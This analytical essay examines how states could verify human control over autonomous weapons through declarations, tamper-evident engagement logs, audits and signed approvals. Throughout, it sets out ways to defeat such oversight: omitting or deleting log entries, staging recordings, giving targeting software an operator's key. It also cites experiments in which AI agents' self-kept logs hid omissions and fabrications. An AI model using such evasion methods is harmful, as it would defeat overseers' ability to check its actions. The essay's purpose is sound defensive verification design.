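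Even the phrase "human judgment" does not specify when a person must decide. In the debate on that wording, Israel argued that a person may exercise judgment through the system's design, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without continuous supervision. Singapore objected to a phrase that seemed to require constant control, which it said would be impossible in air defence. That is a real difficulty, but if Israel's reading prevails, a state could truthfully declare that humans exercise judgment over a weapon that attacks 40 targets without anyone approving any of them individually. A useful declaration would have to name the step at which a person decides and state how many engagements can follow from one decision.

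### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with these elements. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed talks on a binding agreement. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 70 of the 128 members in favour of negotiations, but the group works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" and the conference settled on "develop". It also cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS as reporting that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

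The experts now have two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A News quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as insisting that the path to a binding treaty "is still open". She was disappointed that procedural disagreements kept the conference from reviewing how members were implementing the existing convention. For verification, the missed review matters more than the experts' mandate. The convention's protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, all of which leave physical evidence. Members that cannot agree to discuss compliance with those rules seem unlikely to accept outside checks on software by 2028.

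### Promises made elsewhere

Outside the UN, the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. Endorsing states promise legal reviews, testing, and systems whose methods and documentation their own defence personnel can audit. They also promise to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures. But the declaration sets no common format or deadline for these releases, and each state decides what information is appropriate, so a state could comply by publishing its approval rules or just a press release.

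A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague the same month. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed its 20 principles, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed the text of the previous summit, held in Seoul in 2024. The A Coruña principles include sharing information about national oversight where national security allows. That would be a start on declarations, but the United States and China, whose weapons other governments most want to know about, have not agreed to it.

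### Checking at home

A government that would not show its approval rules to a rival might show them to its own legislature. The weapon's secrets don't need to be hidden from legislators and auditors with security clearances, so they can read classified orders, question commanders, and compare the orders and the commanders' answers with the software settings.

American law already requires some reporting. Under the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing its directive on autonomous weapons. Secretly loosening the directive would therefore break the law as well as a diplomatic promise. The act for 2025 also requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If enacted, the Senate panel's draft rules on human supervision and targeting records would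 give the committees more information to request.

But the Pentagon writes the annual report, so Congress receives another declaration, though it is much better placed than a foreign government to test it. If the report lists only weapons that the Pentagon classes as autonomous, it could leave out a "semi-autonomous" drone that needs only a software change to attack without an operator. Committees would learn more by also asking for a list of every drone that can recognise and track targets, with the modes its software contains and who can switch them on.

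Legislators can also have their staff examine individual attacks. In 2012 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that staff of the congressional intelligence committees visited the Central Intelligence Agency about once a month to watch video of its recent drone strikes and examine the intelligence behind them. A similar arrangement could let cleared staff pick attacks at random and ask to see the operator's command for each one. They would still depend on the agency for a complete list of attacks. The Government Accountability Office's survey of Pentagon AI projects suggests that the records auditors want may also not exist.

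Foreign governments get much less assurance from domestic checking. They cannot read a classified report, and they may suspect that legislators want a hidden autonomous option as much as the army does. Countries without an independent legislature can offer nothing comparable. But where opposition politicians sit on the committees, the government has to worry that a member who finds a violation will make it public, which can give rivals some reassurance.

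### What AI suppliers can observe

Private companies now supply some of the AI that armed forces use, so a supplier might notice a broken promise. The issue became public in February 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, refused to drop contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, declared the company a supply-chain risk.

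OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon and published part of it. The agreement bars the military from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends partly on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. OpenAI also said it would provide the models only through the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and have employees with security clearances involved. It argued that running the models in the cloud rather than on the weapons would help rule out their use in fully autonomous weapons.

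A supplier in that position could in principle observe how often the military uses a model and which requests the safety software blocks. If it may also examine the content of requests, it might notice a program sending thousands of images an hour to be checked for enemy vehicles. It could not observe what happens to the answers. An analyst might study each answer for ten minutes before a commander decides, or a program might pass the answers straight to a drone, and the requests could look the same in both cases.

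Much of the relevant software never reaches such a supplier. An army can train a small drone's recognition model itself or download a free one, then run it on board without a cloud connection. When a supplier is involved, a cleared employee who notices a violation may commit a crime by revealing it, and the company would risk losing a large customer by complaining. Supplier monitoring could therefore give legislators useful extra information if the contract let the company report concerns to them, but it would give foreign governments very little.

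### Whether declarations are worth having

Most of these measures would rely on states to report on themselves, which is common in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body has a right of access and can check what states tell it. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody verifies the reports. At the third, states can only raise concerns with one another. The lowest level has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. The paper also counts 17 agreements with independent verification concluded in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

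The work was done in a two-day research sprint, so the percentages are best read as rough. Counting agreements this way gives a minor regional pact the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. The top category is also looser than its description, because *What 80 Years of Arms Control* lists the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of independent inspection, though American and Soviet inspectors checked each other under that treaty. Still, it is hard to dispute that states have often signed arms control agreements without any means of checking them. A regime of regular declarations on human control would have more oversight than many of those agreements.

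The case against relying on declarations alone is that a cheating state can file one as easily as an honest one. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification body. Its members have exchanged annual reports on laboratories and related activities since 1987, but in most years fewer than half of them filed one. The Soviet Union did file, while running a huge secret weapons programme that Russia acknowledged only in 1992. Wan and colleagues fear that military AI will also end up with voluntary reports and no verification. A false declaration could do harm if other governments became less vigilant because of it or used it as an excuse to stop asking for inspections.

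Supporters of declarations can point to the weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. On 11 February, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to demand an explanation for the Russian troops near its border. Russia did not answer within the required 48 hours, and then stayed away from the meeting that Ukraine requested. The procedure did not prevent the war, but it meant Russia could not claim that nobody had asked. The agreed deadline also made Russia's silence harder to explain away, and the refusal gave other governments one more reason to doubt its assurances.

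Regular filing could also help a government that intends to comply. To report how many drones one operator controls, an official has to find out, and may discover that nobody has set a limit. Legislators can then compare the figures from year to year. If the number rises from two drones per operator to 20, they can ask how each operator still has time to decide. These benefits depend on precise questions. If "appropriate human judgment" is accepted as an answer, officials would get used to repeating that phrase every year without investigating.

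States that want precise questions can start without waiting for Russia and the United States. Wan and colleagues recommend the route that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states began working on in 2007 outside the UN framework. Participants committed to a goal and a two-year deadline, and allowed voting so that no single state could block the result. Wan and colleagues count 111 signatories, though the United States, Russia and China did not sign. A similar group could agree on a common form for reporting on human control and start exchanging completed copies. Its members would mostly be checking states they already trusted, but they would learn which questions armies can answer without revealing too much, and whether any of the answers contradict one another.

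A state could also commit itself to rules it is unwilling to publish by writing down its approval rules for each weapon, keeping the text secret and depositing a hash of it with the implementing organization. It would deposit a new hash each time the rules changed. Investigators of a later attack could then check which rules were in force that day. They would still have to find out whether the soldiers involved followed those rules or some other order.

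## Tamper-evident engagement logs

To find out whether a person decided on a particular attack, investigators need a record of it that the army has not altered. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann described a scheme in which the army records every attack by a remotely operated weapon and deposits only the hashes of those records with the implementing organization. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with some changes. The resulting log would be tamper-evident, meaning that others could detect later changes or deletions but not prevent them.

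The scheme tests for a person in the loop, so a person on the loop would not satisfy it. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt last-second defences against incoming missiles and shells, but they want safeguards on those engagements too.

### One attack, from command to audit

Suppose a drone operator sees an armoured vehicle, marks it as a target and commands the drone to fire. The control console records every command, along with the video and other data on the screen, and a separate camera films the operator's hands on the controls. The record also includes codes identifying the operator and the commander accountable for the attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that both people could carry these codes on physical keys, without which the weapon would not work.

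The army keeps the recording, which starts just before the operator selects the target and, in Altmann's version, ends shortly after the command to fire. A device on the console called a "glass box" stores the recording's hash and the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call these two values together a "use of force identifier". They named the device a glass box because its design, unlike that of a black box, is public, so any government can examine it.

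The drone has its own recorder and glass box. When the missile leaves the drone at 14:02:07, the drone's box detects the launch with its own sensor, through a signal from the weapon, or both. It stores the time and a hash of the data the drone generated. The console sends its identifier over the radio link immediately after the attack, and the box stores that too.

Staff of the implementing organization visit periodically to download the codes from both boxes and check that the boxes work and are properly installed. Altmann adds a quicker route: control stations copy their codes to a national server, and the organization downloads them through a secure channel. Either way, the organization receives codes that nobody can turn back into video, though an enemy might still learn something from the number and timing of the entries.

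Months later, the organization asks for the recording itself. Altmann expects a delay of not much more than a year, and wants it to last until the footage no longer matters to the fighting. The organization could pick the attack at random or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human or a swarm that split into more independent groups than the army had operators to control. The army hands over the recording, the organization computes the hash and gets 56 again, and its staff can examine what operator 7 saw and did.

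If the console records a staged scene, that recording will still match its hash. Altmann therefore claims too much in presenting the hash as a way to make sure that the logged information is "correct and complete".

### What the order of the two times can show

Gubrud and Altmann require the console's time to be earlier than the launch time, because a command given after the launch could not have caused it. In the example, the command came two seconds before the launch. A console time of 14:02:09 would have broken the rule. The rule makes it possible to detect when an army lets its drone fire autonomously and has someone fill in the approval afterwards.

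A command logged before the shot does not prove that the drone waited for it. An autonomous drone might have fired at 14:02:07 anyway, while an operator who knew roughly when it would attack pressed the button at 14:02:05. The identifier in the drone's box shows that the drone and the console had a working link, but it doesn't prove that the drone waited either, because the console sends it only after the attack.

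A small change to the scheme would give stronger evidence. The console could compute a hash of the record up to the command and send it with the command. The drone's box would store that hash before the launch and include it when computing its own. Since nobody can compute the hash of a record that does not exist yet, the command must have come before the drone's entry, whatever the clocks showed.

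The original version depends on accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. After two days without correction, the drone's clock could be more than three seconds wrong, enough to reverse the recorded order of a command and a launch two seconds apart. Satellite navigation signals supply far more accurate time, but an enemy can jam or fake them. An army could also set a clock wrongly on purpose. To reduce the problem, the two boxes could compare clocks whenever they connect and store the difference. Inspectors could also check each box's clock against their own during visits.

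### Weapons destroyed in their own attack

A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, so Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would then compute and store a hash of the drone's data and a hash of the console's.

A drone that explodes leaves weaker evidence than one that comes home, because all the evidence sits in one building under one commander. With a returning drone, a cheat has to make two boxes in two places agree, and one of those boxes can detect the launch itself. The exploding drone's data also ends when its radio signal does. If a hill or a jammer cuts the signal four seconds before impact, the record is missing the last four seconds, when an autonomous drone might have switched targets.

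Altmann acknowledges that someone still has to work out rules for single-use weapons. These are not rare, since many of the small drones that Ukraine builds are meant for a single flight. The scheme is therefore most convincing for large drones that return to base, but an army could make most of its attacks with single-use drones.

### Exposing deletions

Once the implementing organization has collected an identifier, the army cannot erase it. Until then, the identifier is stored in a box on the army's premises. Someone who broke into the box could delete the entry for an embarrassing attack, and the entries around it would look normal.

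A hash chain makes such a deletion visible by computing each entry's hash from the new record and the previous hash. Suppose a box records four attacks, and the records' own hashes are 56, 12, 40 and 73. With the toy chip's arithmetic (multiply by 10, add the new hash, keep the remainder after dividing by 97), the chain's values are 56, 87, 37 and 55. If someone deletes the third attack and recalculates, the chain ends at 70. An inspector who already has the 55 knows that somebody has changed the log.

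An inspector who does not have the 55 cannot detect the change, because a chain that ends at 70 is consistent with three attacks. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks using other software) that has the same limit. The system numbers every entry, so a checking program can report whether an entry is missing or altered. But someone with full control can rewrite the whole log, and only a copy of the latest hash held elsewhere would reveal it. An army that sends out its latest value every night has at most a day to decide which attacks to erase, compared with six months if inspectors collect the value twice a year.

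Chains are also slow to check, because an inspector has to recompute every later link to confirm that one attack belongs to the chain. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that proving one randomly chosen event belonged to a log of 80 million events would take about 800 megabytes of hashes with a chain, compared with 3 kilobytes with their own design.

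The log uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For eight attacks, the computer first hashes each record. It then hashes the results in pairs, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, and so on, to get four hashes. It repeats the pairing to get two hashes and then one, called the root, which changes if any record changes.

To prove that attack 3 belongs to the tree, the army supplies that attack's record and three hashes: the hash of attack 4, the hash covering attacks 1 and 2, and the hash covering attacks 5 to 8. The inspector hashes the record, combines the result with the three hashes in order, and compares the final hash with the root that the army deposited earlier. Doubling the number of attacks adds only one hash to the proof. A tree with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256.

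The inspector must also know that this month's tree contains everything in last month's. Otherwise the army could slightly alter past entries each month and deposit a new root for the altered log. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the log's owner can prove with a similarly small set of hashes that a later version of the log extends an earlier one. Everyone who holds a root must compare it with the others, because an army could show one log to the implementing organization and a different one to its own parliament.

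Gubrud and Altmann want a state to be able to reveal selected details of an attack, but an inspector can check a single hash only against the whole recording. A hash tree would solve this problem, though they proposed neither chains nor trees. If the console hashed each second of video separately and combined the hashes in a tree, the army could hand over 20 seconds and prove that they came from the original recording.

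None of this requires fast computers. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events a second using one processor core in 2009, while an army making 10,000 attacks a day would add one about every nine seconds. Rival states might distrust each other's choice of hash function. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) suggests that if Russia prefers its own standard and the United States prefers SHA-256, they can use both in parallel, and the result stays secure as long as one of them does.

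### Auditing a sample

The hashes are useful only if someone examines the records. Crosby and Wallach point out that an untrusted owner who knows nobody will ever check an entry is free to tamper with it. Watching the video of every attack in a large war would take too many people, so the implementing organization would check a random sample.

If 1 percent of the logged attacks broke the rule, an audit of 300 randomly chosen attacks would find at least one violation with about 95 percent probability, because the chance that all 300 followed the rule is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese and colleagues, uses the same reasoning to check whether a storage company has damaged a customer's files. There, 460 random checks detect damage to 1 percent of the data with more than 99 percent probability.

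To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one illegal attack, auditors need to sample about 60 records if 5 percent of attacks are illegal, about 300 if 1 percent are, and about 3,000 if 0.1 percent are. The size of the log hardly matters, so a sample of 300 works about as well for a million attacks as for 20,000. If each record takes four hours to examine, 300 would occupy ten people for three weeks.

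A clean audit therefore does not rule out cheating. An army that made 100,000 attacks, 300 of them illegal, would pass an audit of 300 records about 41 percent of the time. An audit of that size may be good enough to catch an army that has handed the decision to software across its whole fleet, but it is poor protection against one that uses autonomy only for a few decisive attacks.

The army must also deposit its hashes before anyone draws the sample, and it must be unable to predict which recordings will be drawn. The organization then needs a rule for recordings the army claims to have lost. If the organization requests 300 recordings and receives 294, a disk failure may have destroyed the other six, or the army may be withholding them because they show a violation. Treating lost recordings as a breach of the duty to keep records would at least remove the incentive to lose them.

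### Attacks that never enter the log

The calculation above assumes that the illegal attacks are in the log, but an army that secretly uses autonomous weapons has a strong incentive to leave them out. If it logs 9,900 legal attacks and omits 100 illegal ones, auditors could examine all 9,900 recordings without finding a violation. The log lacks completeness, the property that every engagement is recorded.

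Cryptography inside the log cannot reveal an attack that was never logged. Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this for software in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, and their argument also applies to weapons. Suppose that in one war an army makes attacks A and B, both on an operator's command, and logs them. In a second war it also makes attack C, which nobody approved, and still logs only A and B. The two logs could be identical, with valid signatures and unbroken chains. Any test based only on the log must then give the same result for both wars, so it cannot confirm that an operator approved every attack in the first.

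Engineers who build such logs accept this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach it. Zhao and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a hash chain over the records that an agent's software kept about itself detected none of 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software detected all 28. In *Hearsay* (2026), people and AI models examined such records, and the best reader noticed only half of the alterations.

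Inspectors can compare the log with a second record that the army cannot easily control, checking that each entry in either record has a match in the other. The box on the weapon partly serves this purpose, because it records a launch even if the console has no matching command. To hide an attack, the army would have to defeat that box or use a weapon without one.

Gubrud and Altmann would therefore register every remotely operated weapon with the implementing organization. A register would also make violations easier to prove. If inspectors find an armed drone without a registered box, its owner has broken the treaty whether or not the drone can attack autonomously, and inspectors can read a serial number far more easily than they can judge software. Small drones are again the weak point, because a state could assemble a few thousand in a workshop, never register them, and save them for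 attacks it wants to hide.

Engineers could also fit weapons with a sealed counter that advances by one at every launch and cannot run backwards. If an inspector reads 112 on a drone in March and 131 in June, the log should contain 19 launches by that drone between the two readings. If it contains 17, the army has to explain the other two. The counter needs no clock or radio link and reveals nothing about targets. However, a technician might disconnect it, and it is lost if the drone crashes.

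Inspectors could make the same comparison for a whole army by counting ammunition. Say an army has 1,200 missiles of one type in January, receives 300 more, and has 940 left in December. It has used or lost 560. If it fired 40 in training and an enemy strike on a depot destroyed 25, the log should show 495 launches. If the log shows 470, 25 missiles are unaccounted for. They might have been fired in autonomous attacks, or a depot might have miscounted.

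When a drone explodes on its target, the drone itself is the ammunition, so an army can hide an attack by reporting the drone as lost. Suppose an army issues 100,000 such drones in a year, logs 40,000 attacks and reports that the other 60,000 drones were lost to jamming, crashes and faults. If 5 percent of those reported losses were really autonomous attacks, the army has hidden 3,000 attacks and the totals still add up. Comparing munitions issued with attacks logged therefore works best for expensive missiles, which armies already count carefully.

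An army's own stock records also aren't fully independent evidence. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a company's email gateway provides a good second record of what an AI agent sent because a different team runs it. An army's pilots and quartermasters also work in different units, but they answer to the same government, which can order both to falsify their figures. To do so, it would have to involve more people, any of whom might talk, and keep the figures consistent for years.

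The side under attack has the most independent record. It knows where and when many of the drones struck, so the implementing organization could start from its list and ask the attacker for the matching log entries. If an entry is missing, the attacker either failed to log an attack or did not make it. The list is one of the few ways to find attacks that the attacker left out of its log, though it is not a random sample, and a government at war may invent attacks or blame the wrong army. One attack proven to have lacked human approval would refute a claim that a person approved every attack, but confirming that claim would take evidence covering all of them.

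### False recordings, lost links and war

A glass box stores the hash of whatever data it receives, even if the data are misleading. An army could feed the console old video, or seat someone at controls with a button that is not connected to anything. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge the same weakness in their design, where a dishonest participant can insert garbage that the log then preserves unaltered. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command, and claim only that their method makes the evidence hard to forge.

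The hash limits the time available for forgery. Without it, an army accused of an illegal attack could spend months producing a convincing video. If the box takes the hash within seconds, the army must have the false video ready at the moment of the attack, before it knows exactly what will happen. The video must also match what the drone's own camera recorded, down to the position of moving vehicles. It would be easier to film a real operator watching the real video and pressing a button that has no effect. Inspectors could catch that by examining the console's wiring and software, which armies don't want them to do.

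Lost radio links can leave gaps in even an honest army's logs. If jamming cuts the link after an operator approves a target, the console's identifier may never reach the drone, and a legal attack will look autonomous in the drone's log. If this happens in 8 percent of 10,000 attacks, inspectors will find 800 missing identifiers. An army that cheats by adding 100 autonomous attacks would raise the figure to 900, but heavier jamming could equally explain the increase. Sending a code with the command would help, since the drone would have it before the link failed. Inspectors could also compare units that fought in the same area and ask for console recordings from those with unusually many gaps.

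War makes inspections much harder. No commander will want foreigners visiting control stations near the front, and a visit could reveal where those stations are. Altmann rejects live monitoring of the battlefield because it could impede operations and give enemies useful information. His national server avoids many of the visits, but an army can stop sending codes to it at any time. The boxes would then stay in the army's hands until the fighting ended, perhaps for years. Crosby and Wallach note that a system that relies on trusted hardware has to protect it from an attacker with complete physical access, and here the attacker would also have a government's laboratories.

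A sudden stop in the uploads would at least be visible. A treaty could set a deadline for depositing codes, such as 48 hours, and treat repeated missed deadlines as grounds for an inquiry. Armies would miss some deadlines for innocent reasons, such as losing communications or abandoning equipment in a retreat. But rivals would have reason to be suspicious if an army uploaded on time for two years and then stopped the week before an offensive.

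Altmann thinks the main obstacle is political. He argues that armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks, so they would need to add only the hashing software, the boxes and a way to read them out. He considers the cost negligible compared with developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for a large drone but harder to believe for a cheap one that flies once. His political point also depends on states seeing a ban as in their own interest. AMC Insights (2026) found that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of knowing whether it was happening. For that reason, a government that fears its rival's autonomous weapons might accept glass boxes on its own drones.

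The UN talks have not created any duty to keep such records. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots asked in March 2026 for traceability to return to the draft text, but the report adopted in September left it out.

### What exists so far

In 2024, eleven years after the original proposal, Altmann wrote that the concept still needed research, development and testing. He suggested that computer scientists first simulate the boxes and their communications and systematically study how a state might cheat. Hardware tests would come later and need government involvement. Governments could follow the example of Britain and Norway, which worked together on verifying nuclear disarmament. No public prototype for weapons seems to have appeared since.

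The parts of the scheme are much more mature than the whole. Crosby and Wallach built and measured their log, and web browsers use public logs based on Merkle trees to check website certificates. But these systems run on computers with reliable power and network connections, so engineers cannot learn from them how to build a glass box, which would have to detect launches on a vibrating aircraft, survive jamming and resist its owner's attempts to open it.

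*Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, an unreviewed vendor proposal with sample code, combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree and requires exactly one human answer to every strike that an AI system recommends. This "completeness check" covers only recommendations already in the log. The code does not compare weapon launches with those recommendations, so the check would not catch a drone that fired without one. The sample also uses a simplified stand-in for real digital signatures.

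Governments could test how well auditors detect violations without waiting for a treaty. Zhao and colleagues outline a test for software logs that would suit an exercise range. Testers plant known violations while keeping a full reference record, delete some entries or the independent record, sign the shortened log again, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict. One team could fly drones and secretly let software approve some of the attacks, while a second team, acting as auditors, received only the codes, the recordings it requested and the ammunition accounts. The organizers would know the true number of autonomous attacks, so they could measure how many the auditors found and how many human-approved attacks they wrongly questioned.

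## Authenticated records of who authorized an attack

A log can show that a console issued a command before a drone fired a missile. Investigators will also want to know who gave the command and whether the drone could have fired without it. An army could provide evidence on both points by building drones that fire only after receiving an approval digitally signed by an accountable person.

### One signed approval, step by step

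Suppose drone 5 finds an armoured vehicle and its operator considers an attack.

1. The drone sends the console a picture of the vehicle, its position and a random number that the drone has never used before.
2. The console drafts a short message: drone 5 may attack target 31, inside area 2, until 14:12. The message also contains the random number and a hash of the picture.
3. The operator looks at the picture, reads the message and approves it. A device holding the operator's secret key signs the message, and the console transmits it.
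4. The drone checks the signature with the operator's public key, which technicians loaded before the flight. It also checks that the message is for drone 5, contains the right random number and has not expired, and that the vehicle is still in area 2. If any check fails, the weapon does not fire.
5. The drone and the console both keep the message, and its hash goes into the engagement log.

The signature fails if anyone later changes a field, and each field closes off a different misuse:

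| Field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Target | Approval for one truck covers any truck the drone finds |
| Area | The drone follows the vehicle into a crowded town and attacks it there |
| Time limit | The army uses the approval hours later, after the crew has surrendered |
| Weapon | Fifty drones each attack on a copy of the same message |
| Random number | One drone attacks twice on one approval before the time limit |
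| Hash of the picture | The army later claims that the operator saw a different vehicle |

Gustavus Simmons worked on such problems at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. He explains in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* that authentication has to establish who sent a message and that nobody has since altered, repeated or delayed it.

The operator must know what the device is signing. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for approving transactions, requires the approver to see the important fields and any warnings before approving the transaction's exact hash. Approval of a different hash does not count. The approver must also already have authority over the transaction. A lieutenant who may approve attacks on vehicles but not on buildings could still produce a mathematically valid signature on a message naming a building, so the drone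 needs a list of which attacks each person may approve.

The target field is the hardest to get right. A vehicle has no serial number that a drone can read from the air, so the drone has to compare what its camera sees with the approved picture. If its software mistakes a similar vehicle for the approved one, the approval will still look correct.

An investigator can check the signature years later if the implementing organization received the public key before the attack. Otherwise the army could create a new key afterwards and claim it had belonged to a major who has since died. As with a logged command, a valid message does not prove that the drone waited for it, so inspectors would still need to examine the software or the firing circuit.

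### Codes that control nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have required proof of authority for decades. After the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's science adviser reported that token American guards were protecting hundreds of nuclear weapons in allied countries. Anderson (2020), in *Nuclear Command and Control*, quotes an account of an inspection in Germany and Turkey that found a foreign pilot on the runway in an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

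Kennedy ordered technical controls. The main one was the permissive action link, which the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* defines as a device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. The codes grew from four digits to twelve. Some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

Anderson describes the American rule as "authorization, environment, intent". The president must have authorized the use, the weapon must sense the conditions expected in use (such as the acceleration of an artillery shell), and the officer in command must unambiguously order it. According to the Department of Defense, the intent signal in modern warheads cannot be stored in the weapon, and a human must enter it. This is close to a human decision point built into hardware, but the weapon detects only a pattern of electrical pulses, which a machine that had the pattern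 could also enter.

Crews also need to know that an order is genuine. In a toy scheme from Anderson, a commander and a subordinate share the secret that a genuine order leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 337. An even number means "attack Russia" and an odd one means "attack China", so 686 is a genuine order to attack Russia. An enemy who does not know the secret has a 1 in 337 chance of guessing a number that passes as genuine. The scheme is flawed because an enemy who intercepts 12 can add 337 and send 349, which redirects the attack to China.

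Even a better version would be useless to a foreign investigator. The subordinate knows the same secret as the commander and could have written 686 himself. He knows that he didn't, so he can trust the order, but nobody else can rule it out. If the army later revealed both the number and the secret, the investigator would learn only that someone who knew the secret had written the number, possibly just before the army revealed it. A digital signature is better evidence because the drone can check it with the public key but cannot produce it.

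The two-person rule adds human witnesses. The Department of Defense requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorized act. At a missile console, two officers must each turn a key. However, these witnesses work for the same government, and a rival state has no way to question them.

Even a president may not know whether the lock on a weapon works. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that Strategic Air Command kept the authorization codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 and lied to presidents about it. Others dispute this, saying the zeros were only the use control code. If Blair was right, the lock gave presidents false assurance that a launch required their authorization.

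The designers of systems such as permissive action links wanted to stop thieves, disobedient officers and allies from using weapons without authorization. They did not design these systems to show a foreign observer that a person had authorized an attack. A permissive action link would accept the correct code even if a computer in Washington had sent it without human approval.

### Signatures that a rival can trust

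Designers of treaty monitoring equipment had to produce records that would convince a rival. To detect forbidden nuclear tests, engineers put seismic sensors in steel tubes and buried them in concrete on the other side's territory. Each sensor signed its data, but the host country could disown an embarrassing message by claiming that the official responsible for the key had defected and forged it. Anderson explains that the solution was to have the sensor generate its own key after both sides had sealed the package, so that no official ever held the key.

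In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, Simmons (1988) linked two or more authentication channels, with each party needing to trust only the part it had contributed. Nobody could produce an undetectable forgery unless all the parties conspired, and outsiders could also check the result. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos recommended that the global network monitoring the nuclear test ban use signatures that many countries could verify.

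A drone's control console could sign each approval twice, once with the operator's key and once with a key inside a sealed module from the implementing organization. Forging an approval would require both the operator's key and the module, which would help protect against the army inventing approvals afterwards and against the organization framing the army.

Armies would worry that the module might secretly send other information. In the late 1970s, the United States proposed moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, with Soviet sensors reporting only whether each silo was full. Some signature methods use a random number, and a sensor could try different numbers until the signature contained ten particular bits. That takes about 1,000 attempts on average, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. A module in a control station could leak its position in the same way. The remedy is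 a signature method that uses no random number and allows only one valid signature for each message.

A bigger difference from the seismic sensor is that authenticating a console does not establish that a person was sitting at it when it signed an approval. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, describes authentication as giving confidence that the equipment reports accurately and that its data are unaltered and come from the right device and time. This is enough for a seismometer, because it measures the shaking ground directly. For a console, the same tests confirm only that it signed an approval at a particular time, such as 14:02.

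### A key is not a person

Weapons laboratories found that passwords longer than twelve digits were unusable in battlefield conditions. A digital signature can be hundreds of digits long, and nobody could calculate one by hand, so a device always does the signing. The operator presses a button or types a short code, and investigators have to infer that action from the signature the device produced.

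*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that in office software, the user who requests a task, the program that chooses an action and the system that holds the credentials may all be different. The same can be true of a weapons system, and an army could exploit this by giving its targeting program a copy of an operator's key. Every approval would then have a valid signature, even if the operator never saw the request.

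The secret key is harder to copy if it is kept in a physical token, a small device like the physical keys that Gubrud and Altmann propose, with a chip that generates the key and never releases it. A program could still use a plugged-in token to sign messages, so the token should have its own button that must be pressed for each signature. This takes about a second and needs no radio link beyond the one that carries the approval. The button would prevent careless automation, such as when an operator leaves the token in the console overnight, but it would not stop a government that fits a small motor to press it. Armies would also need spare tokens to replace lost ones, and a program could easily use a spare to sign approvals.

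Biometrics, such as fingerprint or iris scans, tie the approval to a particular person's body. *Provable Authority* links the identity check to each individual transaction, so that a scan at the start of a shift does not cover everything signed later. A fresh scan for every attack might take a few seconds, and gloves, dust or injuries could make it fail at a bad moment. The army also controls the scanner and could feed it a stored scan or change its software to always report a match, so a foreign investigator would have to trust the scanner as well as the key.

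Unlike a scan, console video lets an investigator see whether someone examined the screen before pressing the button. Recording adds no delay, and the video can stay at the station when the radio link is jammed. But the drone cannot check the video before firing, so it is useful only afterwards. An army could also stage it, as with any recording, and the footage would expose operators' faces and screens.

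Requiring a second signature forces a cheating army to involve another person or steal another key. It also lets one signer block an attack that another wants. In 1962 the captain of a Soviet submarine under American depth charges wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

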